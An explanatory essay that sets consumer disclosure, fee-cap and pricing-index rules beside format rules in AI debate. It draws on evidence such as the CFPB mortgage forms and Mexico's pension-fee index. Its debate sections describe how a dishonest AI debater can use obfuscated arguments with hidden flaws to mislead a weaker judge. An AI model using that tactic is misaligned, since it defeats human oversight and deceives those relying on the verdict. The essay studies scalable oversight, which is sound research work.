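# Consumer disclosure, fee-cap and simplification rules as precedents for format rules in AI debate

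## AI debate and the kinds of consumer rule compared with it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot check themselves. Two systems argue about the answer, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. A debater can sometimes defend a false answer with an argument so complicated that nobody finds the mistake. Some researchers have responded with rules about the form of an argument, such as its length or how it must be divided into steps. Regulators of consumer markets face a similar difficulty, because a bank or a shop can profit from offers that customers cannot compare. Their remedies include summary boxes, official comparison figures, caps on fees and limits on product design, and economists have measured the effects of several of these.

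### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for tasks where the usual kinds of training fail. People can demonstrate some tasks to a machine and grade the results of others, such as a robot's backflip. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice without help. In debate, a second AI system would provide that help because it is rewarded for pointing out the flaws.

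In AI debate, two systems see a question and each states an answer (the two answers may agree). They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A *judge* reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, so long as it cannot settle the question unaided. The rules of the contest are called the *debate protocol*. One side's win is the other's loss, so training pushes each system toward whatever raises its own chance of winning. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

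The case for debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a system that plays to win will end up telling the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and not in others. Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to weigh every fact about both places, because each debater raises the point that most damages the other's case.

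In a second example, Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number x, which the judge cannot count. She must also state how many lie below x/2, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half he picks until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. If x has n binary digits, this takes about n rounds, whereas a full count would mean checking about 2ⁿ numbers. More generally, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

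Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a more everyday use of debate. One system writes a large change to a piece of software and the other reviews it. The reviewer challenges one function, then one step inside that function, until the two systems disagree only about which version of a library runs on the live system. A person can check that without reading the rest of the code.

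The 2018 paper also contains a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest debater won 74.4% of games when the liar could change its claim during the game, and 88.9% when the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. The images and the judge were the same in both versions. This was a toy problem, and the debaters could not lie about the pixels themselves, but the commitment requirement is a clear example of a *format rule*, a debate rule that fixes the length, evidence or structure of an argument, whatever its content. The cap on the number of pixels and the requirement that they be real are also format rules.

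### Arguments too complex to check

In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half of the count is false. The theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power to work this out, but real debaters have limits. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people played, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. An *obfuscated argument* has a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find, even when both know the conclusion is false. Debaters usually make one by resting the conclusion on many *subclaims*, smaller claims that together support the larger one, only a few of which are wrong.

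Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography that is not prime. The dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can use a standard test to prove that the number has factors, so one of those two claims must be false. But the honest debater cannot say which one without finding the factors, which nobody can feasibly do. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, since the two sides' arguments look so different. In their debates on physics questions, however, they found cases where the honest and dishonest arguments looked alike.

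That resemblance defeats the original hope. Whether the argument is dishonest or is an honest one on a hard question, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who says that a flaw is unlikely, and another who says that there must be one somewhere. Checking a few steps hardly helps, because almost every step in the dishonest argument is correct. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes the result as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw, which is a good result for someone defending a falsehood.

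How often this happens is less clear. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in its debates but might arise with harder questions. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove that a suitable protocol can handle obfuscated arguments, but their proof covers only claims whose truth does not depend on small errors in their subclaims.

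### Sellers who gain when buyers cannot compare

Fehr and Wu (2025), in *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*, follow the economics literature in defining obfuscation broadly, as any action by a seller that makes it harder for buyers to find out prices and features, whether or not the seller means to mislead them. Ellison and Wolitzky, in *A search cost model of obfuscation*, show that a single firm can gain by making its price take longer to learn, even when every buyer is rational. According to Grubb, competition across the market weakens when comparisons are hard.

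Fehr and Wu set up a laboratory market in which six sellers each set a visible headline price and could attach extra features. Buyers could learn the extras' values and prices only by spending time, which cost them money. When the extras were worth more to buyers than they cost to make, sellers kept roughly a third of the total gains from trade, even after average prices had settled. In about 40% of cases, buyers looked into at most one product. Sellers put their worst features at the bottom of the list, where buyers were least likely to look.

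In a second version, the extras added no value and only split the price into more parts. Half of those markets gradually returned to simple products, apparently because buyers noticed that complicated offers were usually worse and avoided them. A debate judge could similarly learn to distrust long arguments if they were usually bad. But honest answers to hard questions often need long arguments too, so the judge's position is closer to that of the buyers in the first version.

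Unlike a seller who hides a charge and knows where it is, a debater who obfuscates may not know which subclaim is false.

### Five kinds of consumer rule

Suppose a bank offers a credit card with an interest rate of 18%, an annual fee of $48 and a $40 charge for each late payment. It sells the card in twelve slightly different versions and computes interest by double-cycle billing, which averages the customer's balance over two billing periods instead of one. A customer who owes a steady $1,000 all year and pays late twice will pay $180 in interest, $48 for the card and $80 in late fees, for a total of $308 before any interest on the fees. Five kinds of rule could apply to this card, and each constrains something different.

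| Rule | What it constrains | What the law requires | What changes on this card, before the bank reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised disclosure | The description | Sellers state set facts in a set layout and may leave the product alone | The bank prints 18%, $48 and $40 in the same box, in the same order, as its rivals. The customer still pays $308. |
| Composite index | The yardstick | Sellers quote one official figure that combines several prices by a published formula | The bank advertises 30.8%, a year's total charges as a share of the $1,000 owed. |
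| Fee cap | One price | One component of the price may not exceed a limit | The late fee falls to $25 and the yearly total to $278. |
| Product standardisation | The product | Some features must be the same everywhere, so that offers differ on fewer points | The bank computes interest over a single billing period, as every rival must. |
| Menu limit | The range | A seller may offer only so many versions | The bank keeps three of its twelve versions. |

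Disclosure and the index both give the buyer numbers, but disclosure leaves the arithmetic to the buyer, while the index does it for an imagined customer. The 30.8% assumes two late payments a year, and the true figure for someone who always pays on time is 22.8%. Whoever writes the formula therefore decides which customers' costs it describes well. A control market in Fehr and Wu's experiment came close to a perfect index. Buyers saw a single overall value for each product, and prices fell to cost within a few rounds.

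Product standardisation removes a feature from the comparison by making it the same across products. The billing method, for example, makes no difference to the steady borrower above, whose average balance is the same over one period or two. But it can add a good deal to what a customer pays if their balance swings from month to month, and few people would think to ask about it. A menu limit is aimed instead at the confusion caused by having many options. *Strategic Obfuscation and Retail Pricing* argues that manufacturers and retailers multiply sizes and flavours partly to make prices harder to compare, though its German and French shop data show only that this motive cannot be ruled out.

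Real laws mix these kinds of rule. The American CARD Act of 2009, studied in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015), cut late fees to $25 (or $35 for a customer who had also been late in the previous six months), made banks print the monthly payment that would clear a debt in 36 months, and banned double-cycle billing. Theory also offers a reason to mix them. In the model in *The Effects of Regulating Hidden Add-on Costs* (Ko and Williams, 2015), regulating hidden charges can leave people worse off, but a price control never does once disclosure is compulsory.

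### Displacement and offset

A rule covers one part of an offer, and the seller can still change the rest. *Displacement* is a shift of complexity or charges from the part the rule covers to the parts it doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues report that critics of fee regulation call the result Whac-A-Mole, and Bennet (2011), in *What role does economics have to play in contingent charges regulations*, uses the word "waterbed", after a bed that rises in one place when pressed down in another. *Offset* is the share of the rule's benefit that displacement cancels.

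Counting only the annual fee and late fees, a customer with the invented card pays $48 plus $80, or $128 in all. A cap of $25 on each late fee cuts the late fees to $50 and saves the customer $30. If the bank then raises the annual fee by $30, the customer pays $128 again and the offset is 100%. If the bank raises it by $15, the customer pays $113 and the offset is 50%. If the bank leaves it unchanged, the customer pays $98 and keeps the whole saving.

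In *A Simple Framework for Estimating Consumer Benefits from Regulating Hidden Fees*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2014) argue that which of these outcomes occurs depends on how competitive the market is and on the *salience* of the capped fee, meaning how far buyers notice it and take it into account when they choose. In a simplified version of their reasoning, let p be the annual fee, h the late fees, and s the salience of the late fees, from 0 (buyers ignore them) to 1 (buyers count every dollar). Buyers then behave as if the price were p + s·h. The bank earns the part they overlook, (1 − s)·h, without losing customers, so it works like a reduction in the bank's costs.

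Now let the cap cut h by one dollar. The offer looks s dollars cheaper to buyers, so the bank can raise p by s without seeming any dearer than before. It has also lost (1 − s) dollars of unnoticed income, which is like a rise in costs. If the bank passes on a fraction r of any cost increase, then

offset = s + (1 − s)·r.

When buyers take full account of the late fee, s is 1 and the offset is complete, because buyers care only about the total and the bank restores it. The offset is also complete under perfect competition. Rival banks have already returned all their late-fee income to customers through lower annual fees, so when that income disappears the annual fee has to rise by the full amount (r is 1). A single seller facing a straight-line demand curve passes on half of a cost increase, which gives the $15 case above when buyers ignore the fee. Agarwal and colleagues' central estimate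 of the offset for the CARD Act caps was about zero, even though a zero offset sounds unlikely, since it requires buyers to overlook the fee entirely and the bank to absorb the whole loss.

The same measure works for debate if it counts the judge's errors instead of dollars. Suppose a judge gets 30 of 100 debates wrong, and a length limit cuts that to 20 while the debaters argue as before. The dishonest debaters then adapt, perhaps by packing the difficulty into a technical term they no longer have room to explain, and errors rise to 26. The limit initially prevented 10 errors and displacement brought back 6, an offset of 60%.

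Whether format rules would help in debate depends on when rules on form reduce mistakes and whether those conditions hold there. The fee-cap formula gives some reason for worry, though the parallel may be poor. A zero-sum contest between two equally strong systems is about as competitive as a contest can be, and in a market that competitive, banks fully offset a fee cap by raising other prices. But banks do this because they have costs to recover, and a debater has none. A dishonest debater needs some part of the argument where complexity is still allowed and the judge still cannot see through it.

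## Disclosure boxes and key-facts documents

Standardised disclosure leaves the product and its price alone, so any benefit has to come from what buyers do with the information.

### What the main forms require

The *Schumer box* is the table of rates and fees on credit-card offers in the United States. Congress introduced it in 1988, and it is named after Charles Schumer, then a congressman, who sponsored the law. Card companies must list the interest rate, annual fee, late fee and several other charges under prescribed headings so that customers can compare offers. The requirement still applies in 2026.

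An American law of 1968 gave mortgage borrowers a form about the cost of credit, and a law of 1974 gave them another about settlement charges, the fees for services needed to complete a sale, such as valuations and title checks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, pursued cases against lenders for deception. In *Improving Mortgage Disclosures*, FTC economists Lacko and Pappalardo (2008) noted that the forms had not prevented the deception in those cases.

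In October 2015 the Loan Estimate, a single form designed by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), replaced the two forms that mortgage applicants used to receive. Lenders must send it within three business days of an application, and can then generally raise the quoted costs only within small limits unless the borrower's circumstances change. A matching form, the Closing Disclosure, sets out the final terms before the borrower signs. The CFPB later assessed the Loan Estimate's effects in *Integrated Mortgage Disclosures* (2020).

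The European Union applies the same idea to investments. Since 2018, firms that sell packaged investments to the public, such as insurance policies whose value depends on the markets, have had to supply a *key information document* of at most three pages. It is often called the PRIIPs document, after "packaged retail and insurance-based investment products". It covers a fixed list of questions in a fixed order, including what the product costs and what happens if the provider cannot pay. It also grades risk from 1 to 7 and projects returns under several scenarios. The original formula for those projections relied on recent returns, so after a few good years even the more pessimistic scenarios could look attractive, and a buyer who understood the document perfectly could still have been too optimistic. The EU changed the method in 2023, and in December 2025 its negotiators provisionally agreed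 on further changes to the rules for retail investment.

The United Kingdom kept the PRIIPs document when it left the EU and is now replacing it. In December 2025, the British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published final rules for a new "product summary". Firms must still cover costs, risk and past performance, but they have much more freedom over the layout. They could start using the summary in April 2026 and have until June 2027 to switch.

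Each of these forms helps buyers only if they receive it in time, read it, understand it and then choose differently, and the losses at each step compound. Suppose that 80 of 100 borrowers get a form in time and half of those read it. If 60% of the readers understand it and a quarter of those who understand it change their choice, the form changes the choices of 6 borrowers. A redesign that raised understanding from 60% to 80% would increase that number only to 8.

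### Whether the form arrives in time

In Giné and Mazer's *Financial (Dis-) Information* (2016), trained auditors asked about loans and savings accounts at financial institutions in Ghana, Mexico and Peru to learn what low-income customers are told. Staff gave cost information only when asked, and volunteered less than a third of the total cost. How much they volunteered was unrelated to how expensive the product was, so a customer could not assume that a loan with few stated charges was cheap. Staff also rarely offered the cheapest product, most likely because their employers rewarded them for selling more profitable ones.

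A form can also arrive too late to help. Borrowers receive a Loan Estimate only after they apply. Before the new forms took effect, 79% of borrowers in a national survey had applied to just one lender or broker. A borrower who applies to only one gets a single Loan Estimate and has no other to compare it with. When the CFPB asked loan officers how customers presented rival offers, the officers mentioned spoken quotes and non-binding worksheets more often than Loan Estimates.

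An article on the World Bank's finance blog recommends that regulators set rules for when staff must hand over a disclosure, because disclosures are most useful early in a sales visit. It also suggests checking compliance through mystery shopping, which Giné and Mazer used in their audits.

### Whether people understand it

The most detailed tests measure whether people understand a disclosure form. Researchers give participants the form and ask questions about it, so participants are certain to receive it and likely to read it.

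In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007), Lacko and Pappalardo tested 819 recent mortgage customers in 12 places across the United States. Half used the forms then in force, and half used a three-page prototype the researchers had written from scratch. Everyone saw two hypothetical loans and answered up to 25 questions about them. People with the existing forms answered 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 80% for those with the prototype. The difference was larger for complicated loans (56% versus 78%) than for simple ones (66% versus 82%).

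Some of the gain came from printing numbers that the old forms had left out. The prototype printed the total up-front charges on its first page, and the share of people who could not state that total fell from 87% with the old forms to 22%. For other facts, a clear statement was not enough. The prototype had its own line for any balloon payment, a large sum due at the end of the loan, yet 30% of people missed it, the same share as with the old forms. And 24% still could not tell which of the two loans was cheaper, down from 37%.

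The CFPB ran a similar experiment with an early version of its own forms, comparing 430 people who used them with 428 who used the old ones. On questions that asked people to compare two loans, the share of correct answers rose from 63.8% to 83.3%. On questions about where to find a fact on the initial form, it rose only from 77.8% to 84.9%, and that average hides some large movements:

| Question about the initial form | Correct with old forms | Correct with new form |
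|---|---|---|
| What is the loan amount? | 60.5% | 99.1% |
| Which settlement services can you shop for? | 62.8% | 92.9% |
| Can the interest rate change over the life of the loan? | 92.8% | 93.3% |
| How much are your estimated settlement charges? | 86.2% | 46.3% |

The last row shows how a redesign can make one fact harder to find while making another easier to find. The CFPB responded by putting closing costs and the cash needed at closing on separate lines, but it has no evidence on whether that solved the problem. Scores also improved less when the questions used different words from the form, so that people had to understand an idea instead of matching a label. On three such questions about the initial form, the average rose from 60.1% to 66.4%, and one question, about the size of the first monthly payment, accounted for the gain.

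People are poor judges of their own understanding. In the national survey, 89% of borrowers who had received the old estimate form said it was easy to understand, but people using the old forms in the laboratory got about four in ten of the comprehension questions wrong. Lacko and Pappalardo found the same false confidence in 36 long interviews with recent borrowers. Many had loans that cost much more than they believed or carried penalties they did not know about, and some seemed to discover this during the interview. Several had spent a lot of time shopping around.

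### Whether people choose differently

*Information Disclosure and Demand Elasticity of Financial Products* (Giné, Martínez Cuellar and Mazer, 2017) provides the strongest laboratory evidence that a form can change choices. About 1,700 people in Mexico and Peru chose among loans and savings accounts. Each person received a customer profile and could earn a reward by finding the product that suited it best, out of 5 or 10. Some rounds used brochures that real customers had collected from banks, and others used a *key-facts statement*, a simplified summary with the same layout for every product.

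A loan that cost 1% more attracted about 1% fewer takers when people saw the brochures, and about 3.2% fewer when they saw the key-facts statement. The key-facts statement had about three times as much effect as a person's financial literacy, and it helped the least literate most. The effects on savings accounts were smaller.

A change of that size would lower sellers' margins, meaning the share of the price left after covering the cost of one more sale. In the standard model of a firm that sets its own price, the margin equals 1 divided by the price sensitivity of demand. Taken literally, the two estimates imply a margin of 96% with brochures (1/1.04) and 31% with key-facts statements (1/3.19). Actual margins would not fall so far, because the experiment gave every participant a complete set of offers and a reward for studying them, which few borrowers have.

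In 2009 the American securities regulator began to let mutual funds send investors a short summary prospectus instead of the full legal one. In *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2009) gave 186 Harvard staff either the summary or the full version. The staff divided hypothetical portfolios among real funds and were paid according to how the funds performed. The summary saved them time, but they chose much the same funds. Even people who would hold a fund for only a month did not avoid those with a sales charge, although the charge was likely to exceed anything the fund could earn in that time. The summary disclosed the charge but did not show how much a given investor would lose by paying it.

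Stating a charge in money may help with this. In an experiment on Mexican pensions, *Financial Literacy, Information, and Demand Elasticity* reports that workers with little financial knowledge paid much more attention to fees when they saw them in pesos instead of annual percentages. But the change had only a small effect on the fees of the funds they picked, and the choices were hypothetical.

*Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (Bertrand and Morse, 2011) tested the idea with real payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. Many people renew them repeatedly. At a typical charge of $15 per $100, a $300 loan costs $45 for two weeks but $270 if the borrower keeps renewing it for three months. In the study, shops gave some customers their cash in an envelope that showed how such fees add up, next to the much lower cost of the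 same debt on a credit card. Those customers borrowed about 11% less over the next four months. Everyone in the group received the envelope, it did the addition for them, and they were likely to face the same decision again within weeks.

Mortgage regulators have expected a larger response. When the American housing department revised an earlier form in 2008, it predicted savings of $518 to $670 per loan, mainly because it expected borrowers to shop around more. Borrowers had a lot to gain from doing so. According to research that the CFPB cites, interest rates for identical borrowers taking out the same loan in the same market on the same day differed by about half a percentage point between the lowest and highest tenths. That difference was worth about $6,750 up front on an average mortgage.

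But borrowers' behaviour barely changed after the Loan Estimate arrived. The share who applied to more than one lender rose by 3.1 percentage points, mostly among people refinancing an existing loan, and the share who seriously considered more than one did not rise measurably. The laboratory and survey results differ most for settlement services. In the laboratory, the new form raised the share of people who knew which services they could shop for from 62.8% to 92.9%. In the survey, the share of borrowers who found their closing agent by shopping around fell by 6.4 points from 13%. The survey compares different borrowers before and after 2015, so it cannot prove that the forms caused either change, but it makes a large improvement in shopping seem unlikely.

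Borrowers did use the new form in other ways. They were about five percentage points more likely to question their lender and about five points more likely to ask for a change to the loan or closing. This may have saved some of them money without going to another lender, but the extra questions could also be a sign of confusion. Of the 184 loan officers and brokers who answered a voluntary survey, 41% thought the Loan Estimate was more confusing for customers than the old forms, and 29% thought it was less confusing.

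### Why understanding may leave choices unchanged

A borrower can fully understand a loan offer and still see no reason to look for another. In the national survey, 68% of borrowers agreed that most lenders would offer them roughly the same rates and fees. In another CFPB study, more than half of prospective borrowers either believed that the law required their broker or loan officer to give them the best deal or did not know whether it did. A clear description of one loan does not correct these beliefs. Home buyers also worry that they will lose the house if they take time to compare lenders, which may explain why people who were refinancing responded more.

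Conditions at the point of sale also differ from those in a test. Lacko and Pappalardo noted that their participants sat in a quiet room, without a deadline, other paperwork or a salesperson trying to obscure the cost. They thought a better form might matter even more under those pressures. Lauren Willis, a law professor, draws the opposite conclusion in *Is time up for mandated disclosure?* (2019). She recounts that when academics added idle chat from a salesperson to a simulated mortgage sale, people's understanding of the CFPB's new forms fell sharply, without the salesperson having to lie or alter the form.

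Sellers can also learn to work around a disclosure form. Willis cites American food labels, whose detailed nutrition tables took years to design. Food companies then put a "healthy choices" tick on the front of packets, including those of sugary products, and hurried shoppers relied on the tick. This is displacement as defined earlier, because the companies left the regulated table alone and influenced buyers elsewhere on the packet.

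### The case against disclosure, and a rule about results

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, argue that such failures are normal and that better drafting will not fix them. Each new disclosure seems like a small burden, so lawmakers keep adding more, and nobody has time to read them all. A shorter form does not make the product any simpler. Leaving out a complication may mislead the people it affects, while including everything makes the form too long to read. Many people also do not want to make these decisions and would rather follow advice. In a separate article, Ben-Shahar and Schneider praised how the CFPB had carried out its experiment but doubted that the results would hold in real mortgage sales. The later survey evidence mostly supports that doubt.

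One reply is that buyers need not read the forms themselves. Mexico and other countries require lenders to send product details to the regulator in machine-readable form, which the World Bank blog says new companies use to build comparison services. Another reply is that a few careful shoppers can protect everyone else, because a seller who must charge everybody the same price has to set it to keep the careful ones. That argument is weak for mortgages, where lenders quote each borrower individually. The payday envelopes are a better answer to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, because they show that disclosure can change behaviour when it gives one relevant total to someone who will soon face the same choice again. Changing behaviour with a mortgage form is much harder, since people buy homes rarely and have dozens of terms to consider.

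Willis (2015), in *Performance-Based Consumer Law*, accepts much of the criticism and proposes to regulate what customers know, whatever format a firm uses. She compares this to pollution law, which can limit a factory's emissions and let the owner decide how to meet the limit. Her main example is the overdraft fee that a bank charges when a card payment exceeds the customer's balance. The law might require that at least 80% of the people who pay the fee knew about it and its amount when they decided to make the payment.

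Suppose an auditor surveys 200 customers who have just paid a $35 overdraft fee and finds that 120 of them knew about the fee when they incurred it. The bank scores 60% and might have to refund some of the fees. It could raise its score by texting customers before each payment that would trigger the fee, blocking the payment until the customer agrees to the fee, or dropping the fee altogether. A confusing form would no longer be profitable, because the bank would bear the cost of the confusion. For products that are too complicated to explain at a reasonable cost, Willis would ask firms to show that customers are buying products that suit their circumstances.

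Parts of Willis's scheme already exist. Before a drug company can sell certain medicines without a prescription, American regulators require a trial showing that ordinary buyers understand the directions. Britain's Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules in force since 2023, requires financial firms to support their customers' understanding and to test their communications where appropriate, though it sets no pass mark like Willis's 80%. Firms may well prefer a fixed form, since handing one over is easier than making sure that customers understand it. Willis also considers evasion, discrimination and stagnation as possible objections. For example, a firm might teach customers only the answers to the audit questions. She presents the scheme as an experiment and would keep disclosure rules alongside it, partly because a common layout makes products easier to understand.

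### Fixed fields in a debate

A debate protocol could require fixed fields, as a disclosure box does. Each debater might have to state its answer, list the supporting subclaims with evidence for each, and name the subclaim it is least sure of. The protocol can ensure the judge receives all of this before the verdict, which avoids the problem Giné and Mazer found in bank branches. The judge also has two rival arguments to compare, unlike a borrower who applies to one lender.

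The law can make a bank print its late fee in a disclosure box because the bank knows the fee. A debater with an obfuscated argument may not know where the flaw is, so a required field may not reveal it. For example, a debater who falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime can list both of its subclaims and name either as the less certain. No one could fill in the form better, but the judge can understand every entry and be no closer to knowing which subclaim is false.

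Fixed fields are more likely to reduce errors when a debater knows about a weakness and would prefer to omit it, or can do a calculation that the judge cannot. The total up-front charge on the mortgage prototype was one such field. To reduce errors, the debater must be able to supply the fact, the opponent must be able to expose a false entry, and the judge must reach a different verdict because of the fact. An experiment that only asks judges what the fields contained would not test the last requirement. Similarly, the CFPB's laboratory test did not reveal that borrowers would learn which services they could shop for and then not shop for them. Researchers would have to count wrong verdicts on questions whose answers they know, after the debaters have had time to adapt to the form.

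## One official figure for comparing prices

A composite index combines a product's charges into one figure, using weights that a regulator has chosen for the whole market. Buyers don't have to do the arithmetic themselves, as they would with a disclosure box. Examples are the annual percentage rate on a loan and the tariff comparison rate that Britain introduced for household energy.

The weights make an index easy to use, but sellers can exploit them. If a charge counts for less in the formula than in customers' bills, a seller can raise that charge and cut another, and its index will fall while many customers pay more. Mexico's pension firms did this after 2005, and individual account records show how workers and firms responded.

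### Two fees on one pension

In 1997 Mexico began to replace the state pension for private-sector workers with individual retirement accounts run by competing private firms called Afores. *Fettered Consumers and Sophisticated Firms* (Duarte and Hastings, 2012) studies these accounts from 2004 to 2006. Tight investment rules meant that the firms offered much the same product, so fees should have been the main reason to prefer one over another. In June 2005, three of the 15 firms charged only a percentage of the worker's salary, deducted from each pension contribution. The other 12 also charged a yearly percentage of the balance.

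Fees stated as a percentage of salary looked smaller than they were. *Pension Reform in Mexico* (Aguila, Hurd and Rohwedder, 2008) gives the example of a worker who earns $1,000 and contributes $65. A fee of 1% of salary is $10, or 15.4% of the contribution, and some firms charged as much as 1.7% of salary. Aguila and colleagues calculated that fees could consume up to a quarter of a worker's pension savings.

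The two fees fell on different people. If a firm charges a fraction s of salary and a fraction b of the balance, a worker with yearly salary W and balance B pays about

s·W + b·B

a year. Someone who leaves formal employment stops contributing, so W is zero and only the balance fee matters. Such gaps were common. CONSAR's *Informe Semestral al Congreso* (2005), the pension regulator's report to the Mexican Congress, puts the share of accounts with at least one break in contributions at 70%.

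### How the index could fall while costs rose

CONSAR's index converted the salary fee and the balance fee into a single percentage of the balance. Until June 2005 the index spread the fees over 25 years. From July it used a one-year horizon, and firms had to print the result on the front of account statements and show it to anyone transferring an account. The new formula gave far more weight to the salary fee, because the balance fee comes to matter most only as the balance grows over many years.

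Duarte and Hastings calculated that one percentage point of salary fee added about 0.55 points to the old index and 2.07 to the new one. A point of balance fee added about one point to either. With both fees in percentage points, and near the levels that firms charged in 2005,

one-year index ≈ 2.07·s + 0.99·b.

A firm that cut its salary fee by 1 point and raised its balance fee by 1.75 points would therefore lower its one-year index by about 0.34. Under the old formula, the same change would have raised the index by about 1.2. Here is what it would do at an invented firm:

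| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fee on salary | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Fee on balance | 0.5% | 2.25% |
| One-year index | 3.60 | 3.26 |
| Yearly cost with no salary and a balance of 50,000 pesos | 250 pesos | 1,125 pesos |
| Yearly cost with a salary of 100,000 and a balance of 50,000 | 1,750 pesos | 1,625 pesos |
| Yearly cost with a salary of 100,000 and a balance of 150,000 | 2,250 pesos | 3,875 pesos |

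The worker with no salary pays four and a half times as much at a firm whose index has improved. Contributors also lose if their balance is more than about 57% of a year's salary (1 ÷ 1.75). Ignoring investment returns, a balance that size takes roughly nine years to build up at $65 of contributions per $1,000 of salary.

The new formula changed the rankings before any firm had changed a fee. Inbursa, which charged 0.5% of salary and 0.5% of the balance, moved from fourth cheapest to first. Banamex, which charged 1.7% of salary and nothing on the balance, dropped from eighth to twelfth, although a worker with no salary paid it nothing. In its report to Congress that year, CONSAR called a 25-year measure the most suitable for judging how fees affect a worker's return, because most workers would stay in the system at least that long.

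### How workers responded

Before July 2005, 40.4% of workers who changed firms moved to one with a lower index. Afterwards, 63.6% did. The first figure uses the 25-year index and the second the one-year index, so they are not quite comparable, but Duarte and Hastings also estimate that demand became more sensitive to the index. Before the change, a 1% rise in a firm's index reduced demand for that firm by between 0.2% and 0.4%, depending on the firm. Afterwards, it reduced demand by between 0.6% and 1.5%. In both periods, demand barely responded to what workers could actually expect to pay, so workers were following the official number whether or not it described their own costs.

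To see how often it misled them, Duarte and Hastings estimated each worker's future fees from characteristics such as pay, age and employment history. After July 2005, switches divided like this:

| | Lower expected cost | Higher expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to a firm with a lower index | 40.7% | 22.9% |
| Moved to a firm without a lower index | 15.2% | 21.2% |

More than a third of the workers who moved to a firm with a lower index could expect to pay more as a result. Even so, the share of all switchers who moved to a cheaper firm rose from 41.6% to 55.9%. Duarte and Hastings credit the index for this, since most people who switch are contributing and gain from a lower salary fee.

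Better choices may explain less of that gain than it seems. Duarte and Hastings compare the switchers with hypothetical ones who pick firms at random, weighted by market share. Before the change, switching raised the median switcher's expected lifetime fees by 17.7 days' wages, while random choice would have raised them by 39.2. Afterwards, switching lowered them by 8.8 days' wages, while random choice would have lowered them by 5.6. The real switchers' advantage over random choice therefore shrank from about 22 days' wages to about 3. Moving to the cheapest firm would have saved the median switcher about 100 more days' wages.

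A rule on transfers also complicates the comparison. According to CONSAR, from January 2005 a worker who had been with a firm for less than a year could generally move only to one that was cheaper on the one-year index. The rule would raise the share of moves to lower-index firms even if nobody read the index. It may explain some of the change, but it cannot explain all of it, because Duarte and Hastings's "before" period includes the rule's first six months.

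Schwartz, Domínguez and Calderón-Colín (2008), in *Consumer Confusion*, are more pessimistic about this market, concluding that transfers barely responded to fees or returns and generally did not improve workers' pension balances. Sales agents may be part of the reason. In separate work on the system's early years, Hastings found that contact with agents made workers less sensitive to fees. After July 2005, agents had to show the index at every transfer, and Duarte and Hastings think this may have helped the index catch on.

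### How the firms responded

Firms usually submitted fee changes in November, and the new fees took effect early the next year. In early 2006, and again in 2007, they cut salary fees and raised balance fees. The published index fell steeply, as it would have if the firms had been competing on price.

Duarte and Hastings then calculated the most profitable pair of fees for each firm, assuming that its rivals kept their fees unchanged and that any change had to lower its official index. Under the old formula and workers' old behaviour, every firm did best with no balance fee and a salary fee between 1.2% and 1.9%. Under the new formula and workers' new behaviour, every firm did best with no salary fee and a balance fee between 1.5% and 3.4%. Real firms moved in the same direction, though not as far. In the calculation, the new formula alone reversed the incentive, even if workers were no more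 attentive to the index than before.

The balance fee was attractive to firms because few customers left. Only about 10% of account holders switched firms in a year. Duarte and Hastings's *Online Appendix* (2012) estimates that for people who had been out of formal employment for more than two months, the odds of switching were less than a fifth of those for similar people still in formal employment. People outside formal employment paid only the balance fee, so a firm could raise it to collect more from them with little risk of losing them, while its lower index attracted new contributors.

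### Who paid more

Between June 2005 and December 2007, the fee changes lowered expected costs by an estimated 13.5% across all account holders. The firms recovered only some of the revenue they gave up on salary fees. These estimates are less negative than the study's summary, according to which the firms' response erased workers' gains from paying more attention to price.

However, the average doesn't show the transfer from poorer workers to richer ones. Expected costs rose by 43.5% for women and 50.2% for men in the lowest-paid quarter of switchers, and fell by 14% to 22% in the other three quarters. Low earners rarely switch, so the lowest-paid quarter corresponds to roughly the poorer half of all account holders. In the earlier examples of displacement, a bank recovered a capped fee from the same customers, but in Mexico the charges moved to other people, including many who had never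 looked at the index and so had gained nothing from it.

It is unclear how much of the 13.5% fall came from the index. By December 2007 there were 21 firms, and Aguila and colleagues suggest that new entrants, clearer statements and penalties for misconduct all helped lower salary fees.

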